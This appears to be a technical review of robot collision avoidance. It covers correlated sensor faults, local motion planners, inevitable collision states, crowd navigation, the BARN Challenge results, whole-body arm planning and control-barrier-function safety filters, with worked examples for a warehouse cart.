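Teams that combine sensors need to know, above all, how often the sensors miss the same obstacle, which can't be worked out from a separate accuracy figure for each sensor. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed faults in cameras, lidar and radar and found no systematic catalogue of how different faults interact. They also found that public datasets concentrate on weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults.

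They have released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded sensor data, each at four levels of severity. A team can use it to test thousands of combinations, such as a misaligned radar with a dirty camera, without damaging equipment. The software imitates only the symptoms of each fault, so if two sensors in a real robot fail together for a reason that nobody thought to imitate, such as a loose bracket that holds both, the test will not reveal it.

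Field data could reveal such causes, but slowly. If two sensors both miss the same obstacle once in 20,000 encounters, a fleet needs about 200,000 encounters to record ten such misses, and the 95% interval for the rate still runs from about one in 42,000 to one in 11,000. The fleet also needs an independent way to find out what both sensors missed, such as a surveyed map or a temporary third sensor.

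A quicker method would be to recreate conditions likely to make both sensors fail together. Researchers could wet both sensor windows, then present the same cable, glass door and darkly dressed mannequin several hundred times at measured distances. They would record false alarms and every miss by each sensor and by both. If both sensors missed the mannequin in 5% of trials with wet windows, and the windows were wet 1% of the time in service, wet windows alone would cause one joint miss in 2,000 encounters. A team could measure the joint miss rate in a few days on a test site and find how often the windows are wet from the robot's logs.

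## Planning motions that avoid collision

Once a robot detects an obstacle, its local controller chooses a motion to avoid it many times a second, based on an assumption about where the obstacle will be when the robot gets there. The dynamic window approach assumes that every obstacle is stationary. The velocity obstacle method, which rules out velocities that would lead to a collision, assumes that each obstacle keeps its current speed and direction. Model predictive control can use any prediction of the obstacle's motion, but plans only a few seconds ahead.

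### A doorway and a pedestrian

Suppose the warehouse cart drives at 2 m/s towards a doorway barely wider than itself, while a pedestrian walks across in front of the doorway at 1.4 m/s. The cart is 4 m from the pedestrian's path and the pedestrian is 2.8 m to one side of the cart's centre line, so both will reach the same spot in 2 seconds. They collide if the pedestrian is within 0.7 m of the centre line when the cart arrives. With the reaction time and dry-floor braking used earlier, the cart needs 1.6 m to stop.

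*Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996) describes a planner that drove a robot at up to 0.95 m/s among people. The planner lists the combinations of speed and turning rate that the motors can reach before the next update, each of which traces an arc. It discards any combination from which the robot could not stop before hitting something on the arc. It then scores the rest for progress, speed and clearance, and sends the best one to the motors.

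The dynamic window approach keeps a robot able to stop in time among stationary obstacles, provided that the robot's sensors and brakes work as assumed, but it doesn't ensure that the robot reaches its goal. Ögren and Leonard (2002), in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, point out that in some layouts a robot using the original method never gets there.

In the doorway, the method fails because the pedestrian is moving. For the first 1.5 seconds, the pedestrian is outside the strip of floor the cart will cover, so the planner keeps the cart at full speed. The pedestrian then enters the strip 1 m ahead of the cart, which brakes but still hits the pedestrian at about 1.5 m/s.

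A planner can use velocity obstacles to detect that a cart and a pedestrian are on course to collide. In *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles*, Fiorini and Shiller worked out which robot velocities lead to a collision with an obstacle moving at a given velocity. The planner subtracts the pedestrian's velocity from the cart's to get the cart's velocity relative to the pedestrian. If this relative velocity points at the pedestrian, widened by the size of the cart, the two will collide unless one of them changes velocity. The velocities that lead to a collision form a cone, and the planner picks a velocity outside it.

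If the pedestrian keeps walking, they will be clear of the cart's path after 2.5 seconds, so the cart only has to slow to 1.6 m/s. If they stop in front of the doorway after 2 seconds, the cart is 0.8 m away and needs 1.1 m to stop, so it hits them at about 1.1 m/s.

A popular variant, reciprocal velocity obstacles, divides the work of avoiding a collision between the two parties. Missura and Bennewitz explain in *Predictive Collision Avoidance for the Dynamic Window Approach* that it assumes everyone involved is trying to avoid a collision using the same controller. That assumption is reasonable for a fleet of identical carts, but not for a pedestrian looking at a phone. Missura and Bennewitz instead added moving obstacles to the dynamic window approach, which greatly reduced collisions in simulation. Their planner needs the velocity of every obstacle, but the perception software to measure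 it existed only as a mock-up.

Model predictive control plans a whole sequence of commands, carries out only the first and then plans again. Nanyang Technological University's Team Robo built such a planner for the 2026 BARN Challenge, an annual obstacle-course competition that Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, describe. It looks 2 seconds ahead in 20 steps and chooses the wheel accelerations u that minimise

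Σ [(xₖ − rₖ)ᵀQ(xₖ − rₖ) + uₖᵀRuₖ]

plus a similar tracking term for the final step. Here xₖ is the robot's predicted position, heading and wheel speeds at step k, and rₖ is where the route says it should be. The matrices Q and R set how heavily the planner penalises leaving the route and accelerating hard. The solution must also obey the robot's equations of motion and avoid the predicted position of each obstacle, including up to ten moving ones.

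This planner could slow the cart smoothly for the pedestrian, but it predicts moving obstacles from their current velocity, so the phone call would cause the same trouble. It also ignores anything that happens after 2 seconds. Suppose the doorway leads into a corridor one vehicle wide, and a forklift 10 m away is approaching at 2 m/s with a driver who can't see the cart. If the cart drives on, they meet after 2.5 seconds. If it brakes, the forklift reaches it after 4.2 seconds. Neither collision falls within the 2-second plan, so the cart drives in. Even if it then braked, it would stop 1.6 m inside, and backing out at 0.3 m/s would take more than 5 seconds, so only the forklift driver could prevent the crash.

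### Inevitable collision states

The cart in the corridor is in an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as a state from which the robot eventually collides whatever it does next. *The region of inevitable collision*, part of a planning textbook, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 m from a wall. A planner that checks only for present contact would report no problem because the vehicle has not hit anything yet. The set of such states grows quickly with speed.

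Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, argued that a safe planner must account for the robot's own dynamics, the future motion of obstacles and, in general, an unlimited time ahead. The dynamic window approach ignores the obstacles' motion, and velocity obstacles in practice ignore collisions beyond a chosen time. Fraichard showed that to avoid something that approaches head-on at speed w and never stops, a robot has to brake and then reverse until it is retreating at the same speed. This takes a gap of (v + w)²/(2a). Excluding reaction time, the cart needs 2.9 m for an approaching walker and 1.0 m for someone standing still.

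Museum robots that used these planners nevertheless worked in crowds without noticeable collisions. Fraichard's deliberately provocative explanation was that visitors avoided the robots, and that the robots might have hit people who could not see them. Students may likewise have helped Macenski and colleagues' robots avoid collisions. A collision-free record among alert adults is therefore weak evidence that a robot will avoid hitting children or people carrying boxes.

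A planner can only check a limited time ahead, so engineers can require every plan to end in a manoeuvre already known to be safe. At each update, the planner works out where the next command would take the robot and checks whether it could brake to a halt from there without leaving free space. If so, the robot carries out the command and stores the braking manoeuvre. If not, it carries out the manoeuvre it stored at the previous update. A robot that starts with a safe manoeuvre therefore always has one, as long as its brakes work as modelled and the space stays free for as long as the check assumed. For a drone, the manoeuvre might end in a hover.

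In the doorway, the rule makes the cart begin to stop 1.6 m before the pedestrian's line unless the pedestrian has already passed. The cart comes to rest after 2.5 seconds, just as the pedestrian leaves its path, and loses about a second altogether. If the pedestrian stops to answer the phone, the cart waits. (A real cart would also need some margin.)

A stationary cart can still be hit. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* notes that nobody can in general guarantee safety forever among moving obstacles, although its method does so in two special cases. Many designers settle for passive safety, a weaker guarantee that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. This is a sensible minimum for a cart among pedestrians, but it isn't enough in a corridor used by forklifts.

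### How fast to approach a blind corner

The rule also limits speed where the robot can't see. Suppose a person steps out of hidden space at distance d and walks straight towards the cart at speed w. The person keeps walking while the cart reacts and brakes, so the cart is at rest before they meet only if

v·t + v²/(2a) + w·(t + v/a) ≤ d

The table gives the highest permitted speed for a 0.3 s reaction time. The walking speed is 1.4 m/s, and the wet floor halves the braking.

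| Distance to hidden space | Person steps out and stands still, dry floor | Person walks towards cart, dry floor | Person walks towards cart, wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.3 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 3 m | 2.9 m/s | 1.8 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| 4 m | 3.4 m/s | 2.3 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

The same limits apply in open spaces when a sensor has a short range. If a lidar reliably detects dark overalls only within 3 m, the cart should drive at no more than 1.8 m/s on a dry floor, even in an empty hall.

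The cart can see farther into a side aisle if it keeps farther from the shelves as it approaches the corner. When it is 2 m from the corner and 0.5 m out from the shelves, it can see only 25 cm into the aisle, measured 1 m beyond the corner. At 1.5 m out, it can see 75 cm. A person walking out then comes into view about 0.36 s earlier, which is more than the cart's whole reaction time. Removing the bottom boxes from the corner shelf might help more than any change to the planner.

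### The freezing robot problem

A planner that allows for everything a crowd might do may reject every forward path as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough, so the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

A planner can find every path blocked partly because its uncertainty about where people will be grows with time. If its estimate of a walker's sideways speed can be off by up to 0.5 m/s, its prediction of the walker's sideways position can be off by up to 0.5 m after one second and 2 m after four. By then a single person could be anywhere across a 4 m aisle, so a planner that looks four seconds ahead treats the whole aisle as blocked.

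Better predictions of each person's motion don't fully solve this. When two colleagues walk side by side towards the cart in a narrow aisle, even a perfect forecast of where they would walk if the cart were not there leaves no gap for it. A human driver would expect them to move apart, but a planner that predicts people separately from the robot can't account for this.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, therefore predicted the people and the robot together. They began with a separate probability distribution over each one's possible future paths. They then multiplied the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair and every moment:

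1 − α·exp(−D/(2h²))

where D is the distance between the two, α sets the strength of the effect and h the width of the safety margin. With α = 1 and h = 0.5, a moment at 0.5 m apart multiplies the probability by 0.63, and a moment at 2 m apart by 0.98. Combinations in which people and robot make room for each other become the most probable. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination, then repeats the calculation.

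In lunchtime tests over about three months, the robot had to cross 6 m of a university cafeteria among unscripted customers. It completed 488 of about 800 attempts. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), reports that the best joint planner did about as well as a human operator at densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A planner based on the dynamic window approach was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

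Joint prediction depends on people noticing the robot and giving way. The first version of the cafeteria robot was a camera and a laptop on a low base, and customers hardly noticed it. The researchers added arms, a tablet for a face and a sun hat, which helped. An operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot during every run and probably influenced the crowd. The results are therefore weak evidence of how safe the robot is near someone who is looking the other way. Repeating the trial with distracted actors at low speed would measure how much of the safety came from customers avoiding the robot.

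The calculation can also become very large. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, estimated that covering the possibilities for n people over T steps takes on the order of 2^(2nT) samples. For five people and ten steps that is about 10³⁰, so practical planners have to rely on a small selection of likely paths.

A planner can also keep the robot moving by accepting some risk. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff et al.) found that avoiding every possible inevitable collision state made a robot stop too often in crowds. The paper instead estimates the probability of collision from each state and lets the planner accept a chosen level. That level is hard to choose. If the warehouse cart passes 100 people an hour, a target of one collision per million hours allows a risk of 1 in 100 million per encounter. Replanning will prevent some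 of the predicted collisions, but no model of pedestrians is known to be accurate at such small probabilities.

Other researchers learn social behaviour from data. Trautman and colleagues describe a method that infers pedestrians' preferences from a large set of recorded walks, then chooses the robot paths that disturb walkers least. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, by Fan, Cheng and colleagues, addresses both freezing and the problem of a robot losing track of its position when a crowd hides too much of the scene. Learned planners can pick up habits that are hard to write down as rules. However, people may not treat a robot as they treat each other, and training doesn't guarantee that the planner will respond well to someone who behaves differently from the people in the data.

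For a warehouse, it makes sense to let a social planner choose the path and the stopping rule limit the speed. Driving slowly makes the two compatible. At 2 m/s the cart takes 1.3 seconds to stop, during which the walker in the aisle could drift 0.65 m sideways. At 0.5 m/s it stops in 0.55 seconds, after travelling 0.21 m, and the walker could drift only 0.28 m. The cart can then use gaps that were too risky at full speed, without relying on people to make way.

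### Tight spaces

The BARN Challenge tests whether a robot can get through a narrow course without pedestrians. Each team programs the same small wheeled robot, which has a 2D laser scanner and a top speed of 2 m/s. The simulation round uses 50 unseen courses with ten trials on each. A run scores zero if the robot collides or fails to arrive, and up to 0.5 if it arrives quickly. The finals use courses made of cardboard boxes, with a few centimetres of clearance around the robot. The table combines the rescored simulation results and the hardware results from the organisers' web page, BARN Challenge (2026).

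| Year | Best simulation score (maximum 0.5) | Winner's counted successes on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.459 | 8 of 9 |
| 2023 | 0.464 | 9 of 9 |
| 2024 | 0.476 | 6 of 9 |
| 2025 | 0.488 | 7 of 9 |
| 2026 | 0.498 | 7 of 9 |

The 2026 score, from the Beijing Institute of Technology's team IN2BOT, implies at most two failures in 500 simulated trials. On the real robot, the same team succeeded in 7 of 9 counted trials. Near-perfect results in this simulator therefore don't carry over to physical courses built from cardboard boxes. The hardware results don't show that planners are getting worse, because the organisers made the 2026 courses longer and tighter.

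The counted trials also overstate the teams' success rates, because only each team's best three trials on each course count. Across all the attempts that Xiao and colleagues list, IN2BOT succeeded in 7 of 18, or 39%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 64%. EW-Glab, from Ewha Womans University, also succeeded in 7 of 18, although its official result was 5 of 9. The four finalists together succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts. Radio interference from a neighbouring race caused some of the problems, and EW-Glab could not connect to the robot for most of its session on the third course.

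Most of the successes came after teams had adjusted their software to the course. Teams couldn't do this before their first run on a course, and only 1 of those 12 runs succeeded. This is probably the most relevant figure in the report, because a warehouse operator can't retune a cart for every new stack of pallets. IN2BOT also took about five times as long as a person driving the robot by remote control.

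None of the winning teams in 2025 or 2026 used machine learning. IN2BOT steers towards gaps in the laser scan and blocks forward motion whenever something enters a zone that grows with speed. The team avoided optimisation-based planners because small errors in modelling the clearance can make the robot touch a box. Learned planners are competitive in simulation, though. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) reached the goal on 86.3% of the 300 public courses and collided on 3.0%. It did neither on the remaining 10.7%, so it got stuck more than three times as often as it collided.

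The challenge provides much less information about moving obstacles. Team Robo, the only 2026 team to design for them, scored 0.124 out of 0.5 in the simulated courses with moving obstacles, and 3 of 9 in the finals. The organisers plan to drop moving obstacles for the foreseeable future because so few teams work on them. The results would be far more useful to anyone choosing a planner for a busy building if the organisers kept moving obstacles and published the success rate over all attempts.

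### Planning for the whole body

Treating the robot as a point works for a cart, which keeps its shape, but not for an arm, which changes shape as it moves. For each set of joint positions, the planner has to calculate where every link is and how far it is from every obstacle and from the rest of the robot. It also has to check the motion between those positions. If the hand moves at 1 m/s and the planner checks every 0.1 s, the checked positions are 10 cm apart, and a 3 cm shelf post can fit between them.

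Many mobile robots plan for the base first and the arm afterwards. This is simpler, but the base may park where the arm can't reach its target or where the elbow has no room to bend. Planning both together lets the robot fold its arm as it passes a post and start reaching before the base stops. But the search is much larger, because a base has three variables (two for position and one for heading) and a typical arm adds seven joints. With only ten values for each, there are 10 billion combinations, so planners sample or optimise instead of trying them all. The safe final manoeuvre has to stop the arm as well as the base.

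Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body Motion Planning and Safety-Critical Control for Aerial Manipulation*, planned motions for a six-rotor drone with a three-joint arm. They modelled each propeller, arm link and obstacle as a superquadric, a shape that can vary smoothly between a box and an ellipsoid. The planner finds a route midway between obstacles for the hand to follow, while virtual springs push every part of the robot away from the obstacles.

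In simulation, this planner kept about twice as much clearance as RRT*, a standard method that builds a tree of random motions, and RRT* took more than 800 times as long. A version that modelled obstacles as ellipses was slightly faster, but its path overlapped an obstacle. In an indoor experiment, the drone picked up an object without a collision in wind from an industrial fan. Cameras around the room measured the exact positions of the three obstacles and the target, and the planner worked in two dimensions. The method can therefore run on a real drone, but the experiment did not test how often it would fail outdoors with only the drone's own sensors. Yang and colleagues plan to extend it to three dimensions and narrower gaps.

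A robot also blocks its own view. An arm reaching into a shelf hides the space behind it from a camera on the base, and a large box the arm is carrying can hide almost everything from a camera on the wrist. The arm may be unable to move if the planner treats all hidden space as occupied, and may hit something if the planner treats it as free. The robot can often solve this by looking before it moves, which takes extra time. *COMPASS* (2025) provides 80 simulated scenes for testing such planners. Some hide the target, others leave little room for the arm, and the hardest do both.

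*SyncTwin* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses stored 3D models of objects, built from five to ten photographs, to fill in surfaces the camera can't see. During the task, a fixed depth camera tracks each object, and the software places the complete model in a simulation even if only one side is visible. A planner then uses the simulation to steer the real arm. The researchers placed four boxes near the moving arm, one at a time, and ran 80 trials for each condition. In the scores below, a slight touch that doesn't move the box counts as 0.8 of a success.

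| Motion of the box | Box new to the system | Box with a stored model |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on the spot | 85.5% | 93.5% |
| Entering the arm's path at 0.2 m/s | 71.5% | 78.8% |
| Entering the arm's path at 0.5 m/s | 35.8% | 44.5% |

Stored models helped in every condition, and NVBlox, which maps space as small cubes, scored only 50.3% on new boxes turning on the spot. But at 0.5 m/s, about a third of walking speed, the arm failed more often than it succeeded. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to slow perception, lag in the arm and a planner that doesn't predict how obstacles move. For a new object, updating the scene takes about 185 ms and planning about 49 ms, and the planner starts a new cycle only every 100 ms. At 0.5 m/s, a box can move 17 cm before the arm gets its new command, more than the full width of the smallest box. The planner treats obstacles as static, the same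 assumption that fails in the doorway. Predicting each box's motion from its current velocity would be a natural first improvement, though it would not help with a box, or a person's hand, that suddenly changes direction.

### Permitted contacts and dangerous loads

The planner keeps a list of the contacts the arm is allowed to make, and has to update it as the task proceeds. When an arm picks up a box from a shelf, for example, only the fingers may touch the box before the grasp. After the grasp, the planner treats the box as part of the robot's shape and checks it for collisions with shelf posts and people. For the first few centimetres of the lift, the box is also allowed to rub against the shelf. If the software still permits that contact by mistake after the lift, the arm can drive the box into the shelf at full speed without the planner reporting a collision.

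These contacts need force limits because small position errors can produce large forces. An arm with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre presses with 100 newtons if the shelf is 5 mm closer than expected. If the controller lowers the stiffness to 1,000 newtons per metre, the force is 5 newtons. A softer arm positions its load less precisely, so engineers usually soften it only near a planned contact.

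Some loads can cause damage without a collision. For example, a robot arm carrying coffee over a laptop could spill it and ruin the laptop. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a photograph of the scene and the robot's instruction to a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together. The model first checks for tasks that should be refused, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise it lists risky pairs of objects and where the load must not go, such as above the laptop. The software turns this list into a region of space, and an obstacle-avoidance method steers the load around it.

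In simulation, the system completed 81.4% of runs without entering a hazardous region, compared with 51.7% for plain obstacle avoidance. These averages include harmless versions of the tasks, at which plain avoidance always succeeded. On the three hazardous tasks, the system averaged 66% and plain avoidance 3%. The system also refused all 96 tasks that nobody should carry out and none of the 183 others. On a real arm, it carried the coffee safely in all five runs and a dripping steak in four of five, while plain avoidance succeeded in one of five runs with each. With only five runs, the coffee result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%.

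The vision-language model can also miss hazards. In a preliminary test with the researchers' tools, GPT-4o, which they used in these experiments, missed 7.5% of hazards. GPT-6 missed 3.8% but cost more than four times as much. The system also takes its picture only once, before the arm moves, so it can't protect a laptop that someone puts down afterward. Updating the picture during the task would address this, and researchers could test it by moving the laptop after the arm has picked up the cup.

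## Enforcing safety limits in the controller

A planner can send an unsafe command because of a software fault, a late update or a situation its designers never considered. A safety filter between the planner and the motors checks each command and changes any that would take the robot out of the safe set, the states from which it can still avoid a collision. The filter doesn't depend on how the planner works, so engineers can use the same filter with a hand-written or learned planner. They can also prove that the filter prevents collisions, provided the brakes, sensors and obstacles behave as the proof assumes.

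### The barrier condition

Engineers describe the safe set with a function h of the robot's state (its position, heading and speed, for example). The function is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside, so the filter has to keep h from falling below zero.

It could ignore h until it reached zero and then forbid any further decrease, but the robot might arrive at the boundary at full speed and need a violent correction. A control barrier function limits the decrease earlier, through the condition

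ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, it may not fall at all.

This is enough because the condition keeps the product h·e^(αt) from decreasing. The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above. So h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which is always positive if the robot starts with a positive h.

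The function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if the motors can always produce a command that satisfies the condition, as Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, explains. For many robots, the equations of motion have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the command. The barrier condition is then a linear limit on u, and the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the planner's:

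minimise ½|u − u_plan|²

subject to ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh and the limits of the motors

Here ∇h describes how h changes with each part of the state. If the planner's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. The problem is small enough for a robot's onboard computer to solve hundreds of times a second.

### A cart approaching a wall

Suppose a cart is at distance d from a wall, approaches it at speed v and can brake at up to a. It needs v²/(2a) to stop, so the safe set is described by

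h = d − v²/(2a)

(Reaction time comes in later.) Let u be the commanded acceleration, which is negative when the cart brakes. The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate u, so

ḣ = −v − vu/a

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ −a + aαh/v

The simpler choice h = d would not work with this condition. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the command, so the filter could not enforce the condition by adjusting the command.

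At 2 m/s with a = 2 m/s², the braking distance is 1 m. When the cart is 1 m from the wall, h is zero, the limit on u is −2 m/s², and the filter brakes fully. The cart stops just as it reaches the wall.

Now suppose worn brakes deliver only 70% of a, or 1.4 m/s². The square of the cart's speed at the wall is then 2² − 2 × 1.4 × 1 = 1.2, so it hits at about 1.1 m/s. The theorem still holds, because it applies only to carts that can brake at 2 m/s².

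The choice of α affects how much such an error matters. The table assumes that the planner keeps asking for 2 m/s.

| α | Distance at which braking starts | Result if the brakes reach only 1.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 3.0 m | Slows in time |
| 10 per second | 1.2 m | Hits the wall at about 1.0 m/s |
| Very large | 1.0 m | Hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s |

With α = 1 per second, the filter never needs more than about 1 m/s² of braking, so the worn brakes are still strong enough. However, this cart gets within half a metre of the wall 0.4 s later than one that brakes at the last moment, and within 10 cm of it 1.3 s later. These delays hardly matter in an aisle but add up at a loading dock. A small α doesn't help if the cart first detects the wall at 1 m, because h is already zero by then.

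### Computing the safe set against the worst disturbance

The braking formula is enough for the wall, but the safe set has a more complicated shape when the robot has to steer or the obstacle moves. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes this set numerically as a game between the robot and an opponent. The robot chooses commands that keep it away from obstacles, while the opponent chooses the worst disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a slippery patch or a pedestrian changing direction. The value of a state is the smallest distance to an obstacle that would occur if both sides played perfectly. If the value is negative, the opponent can force a collision.

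A computer works backwards in time:

1. Divide the possible states into a grid and give each grid point its present distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. For each point, find the value that results from a short step in which the robot makes its best move against the worst disturbance.
3. If the present distance is smaller than that value, use the present distance instead.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

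Derajić shows that without a disturbance, the value for the approaching cart is exactly d − v²/(2a). If slopes and slippery patches can change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.3 m/s², the cart can brake at only 1.7 m/s² in the worst case and must begin braking 1.18 m from the wall.

The main limitation is the size of the grid. *CN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) used a grid of 80 × 80 × 20 × 10 points, or 1.28 million, for a wheeled robot and one pedestrian, and computed the values in about 10 seconds. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, a position and a velocity for each joint, so even ten values per variable would require 100 trillion points. According to *CN-CBF*, grid methods are practical up to about five or six variables. Each solution also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles.

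Derajić therefore computes many solutions in advance and trains a neural network to approximate them. The network estimates only how much the robot's motion reduces its margin, such as the braking distance. The software subtracts this estimate, which can never be negative, from the measured distance. An error in the network therefore can't make the filter treat a detected obstacle as free space, but it can make the estimated braking distance too short. For larger systems, Derajić replaces the grid with a search over extreme commands, such as full braking or full left turn. The best command is always one of these extremes if the equations and motor limits are both linear in the command. This search produced candidate barrier functions for systems with up to 13 state variables.

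For moving obstacles, Derajić and colleagues compute the values in terms of the pedestrian's position relative to the robot. A collision then always occupies the same region of the grid, so one network works for every pedestrian. Generating the data and training the network took about six minutes, compared with about 35 hours for an earlier method that handled all the obstacles together. The software combines the separate values h₁, h₂, … into one with a smooth version of the minimum:

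h = −(1/β)·ln(e^(−βh₁) + e^(−βh₂) + …)

The result is always below the smallest individual value. With β = 4, the setting Derajić and colleagues tested, two equally close pedestrians lower h by an extra 17 cm, and 15 lower it by an extra 68 cm. This makes the robot more cautious in a crowd, but it doesn't ensure that the robot can avoid everyone at once, because the move that avoids one pedestrian may lead into another. The team suspects that this approximation is the main reason their success rate fell as the crowd grew.

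### Robust predictive control

Model predictive control can fail to detect a collision that would happen just after its plan ends. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the last planned state to lie in a terminal set, which contains only states from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. Like the stored braking manoeuvres in the previous section, this ensures that a robot with a valid plan now also has one at the next step. It can drop the command it has just carried out and add one to the end of the plan that keeps it in the terminal set. This assumes that the robot moves exactly as predicted and that the obstacles on its map don't change.

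Robust predictive control allows for prediction errors by tightening the plan's limits. Suppose disturbances can again change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.3 m/s². Without corrections, the cart could be 0.6 m from its planned position after 2 seconds. A fast feedback loop can hold it within a fixed band, or tube, around the plan. If the loop corrects by 4 m/s² for each metre of position error and 4 m/s² for each m/s of speed error, the cart stays within 7.5 cm of the plan however long the plan lasts.

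These corrections can use up to 0.38 m/s² of the available 2 m/s² of braking, so the planner may use only 1.62 m/s². It must also end its plan 7.5 cm short of the wall. At 2 m/s, the cart must therefore start braking at least 1.31 m from the wall.

| Method | Distance needed to stop from 2 m/s | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function, no disturbance | 1.00 m | A formula worked out by hand |
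| Reachability, disturbance up to 0.3 m/s² | 1.18 m | Done in advance, but grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Robust predictive control, same disturbance | 1.31 m | A new optimisation on the robot for every plan |

The tube requires an extra 13 cm because it reserves braking for corrections that the cart may never need, but it doesn't need the grid and can handle robots with more joints. In Derajić's tests on a delivery robot, ordinary predictive planners took about 3 to 7 ms per plan and ran 20 times a second, while the safety filters ran 200 times a second. It makes sense to combine a predictive planner that slows the robot early and smoothly with a filter that catches what the planner misses.

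### When the assumptions fail

The next table uses the earlier example of the cart moving at 2 m/s with a filter that brakes at the last moment. Each row lists one assumption that fails and the distance at which full braking must begin to allow for that failure.

| What is different from the model | Result without a margin | Full braking begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stops at the wall | 1.0 m |
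| Brakes deliver 1.4 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² | Hits the wall at 1.1 m/s | 1.4 m |
| Brakes respond 0.3 s late | Hits the wall at 1.5 m/s | 1.6 m |
| Wall is 20 cm closer than measured | Hits the wall at 0.9 m/s | 1.2 m |
| Obstacle approaches at 1 m/s | They meet at a combined 2.2 m/s | 2.0 m |
| All four | – | 4.0 m |

None of these margins is extreme, but together they quadruple the distance. If the cart detects obstacles at 2 m, a filter with no margins would let it drive at 2.8 m/s, and a filter with all four would limit it to 1.1 m/s. Much of the engineering work is therefore measuring the real limits so that the margins can be smaller.

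**Model error.** Engineers usually allow for model error by designing for the weakest brakes, heaviest load and wettest floor in the operating conditions. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) shows the drawback in a simulation of a truck following a vehicle that brakes hard. Air drag, engine behaviour and delays missing from the model pushed the barrier function h below zero, although the truck did not crash. A fixed margin kept h positive but made the truck leave larger gaps even at constant speed, which would probably invite other drivers to cut in. The paper proposes a margin that engineers can tune to be stronger near the boundary of the safe set.

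**Actuator limits.** A barrier function based only on distance can demand more braking or turning than the motors can deliver. A safe set that respects the motor limits is smaller, so the filter has to intervene earlier. Derajić compared a hand-tuned, distance-based filter with the learned one in a simulated forest, where each steered a drone whose own controller ignored obstacles. Over 200 runs, the hand-tuned filter succeeded in 58.5% and the learned one in 91.5%. When the size of the trees changed, the rates were 45.0% and 90.5%. Some of the gap may be due to the tuning.

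To account for delay, the filter can predict where the robot will be when its command takes effect and calculate h for that state. For the cart, this means subtracting the 0.6 m it travels in 0.3 s. The prediction has to use the longest delay, not the average, so one slow software process can make the robot more cautious all the time.

**Wrong obstacle positions.** Engineers can enlarge every obstacle by a bound on the perception error, such as the conformal bounds described earlier. The drone filter of Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Acceleration Control Barrier Filter for Efficient UAV Obstacle Avoidance*, instead uses an inequality that holds for every probability distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. That is the sense of "distributionally robust". To keep the chance of underestimating the danger below p, it adds a margin of

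σ·√((1 − p)/p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted distance. If σ is 5 cm, the margin is 15 cm for a 10% risk, 50 cm for 1% and 5 m for one in 10,000. If the engineers knew that the errors followed a normal distribution, 19 cm would be enough for one in 10,000. Protection against every possible distribution is affordable only for fairly large risks, and Mandaokar and Rinner allow a total of 10% per step in their simulations. (This is an upper bound, so the actual risk may be much lower.)

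These margins cover only obstacles that the robot has detected. If a pallet comes into view within the braking distance, h jumps from positive to negative, and no command can restore it in time. Derajić's simulated warehouse robot drove at a constant speed, so it could avoid obstacles only by steering. It could see 3 m in each direction and needed 2 m to turn parallel to a flat wall, which left about 1 m to spare, but an inside corner between two shelves can use up that metre.

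**Obstacles more agile than assumed.** Many filters assume that an obstacle will keep its current velocity. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (Sah, Banday and Keshavan, 2026) shows in simulation that such a filter can fail undetected, because it still finds commands that satisfy its own condition. In one run, the filter's condition held in 92% of control cycles, but in 6.9% of cycles the obstacles' manoeuvres made h fall faster than the condition allows, and the robot collided. In a series of trials with 15 obstacles that turned and changed speed without pursuing the robot, h became negative in 54% of trials and the robot collided in 10%. Counting only collisions would therefore have missed most of the trials in which the guarantee failed.

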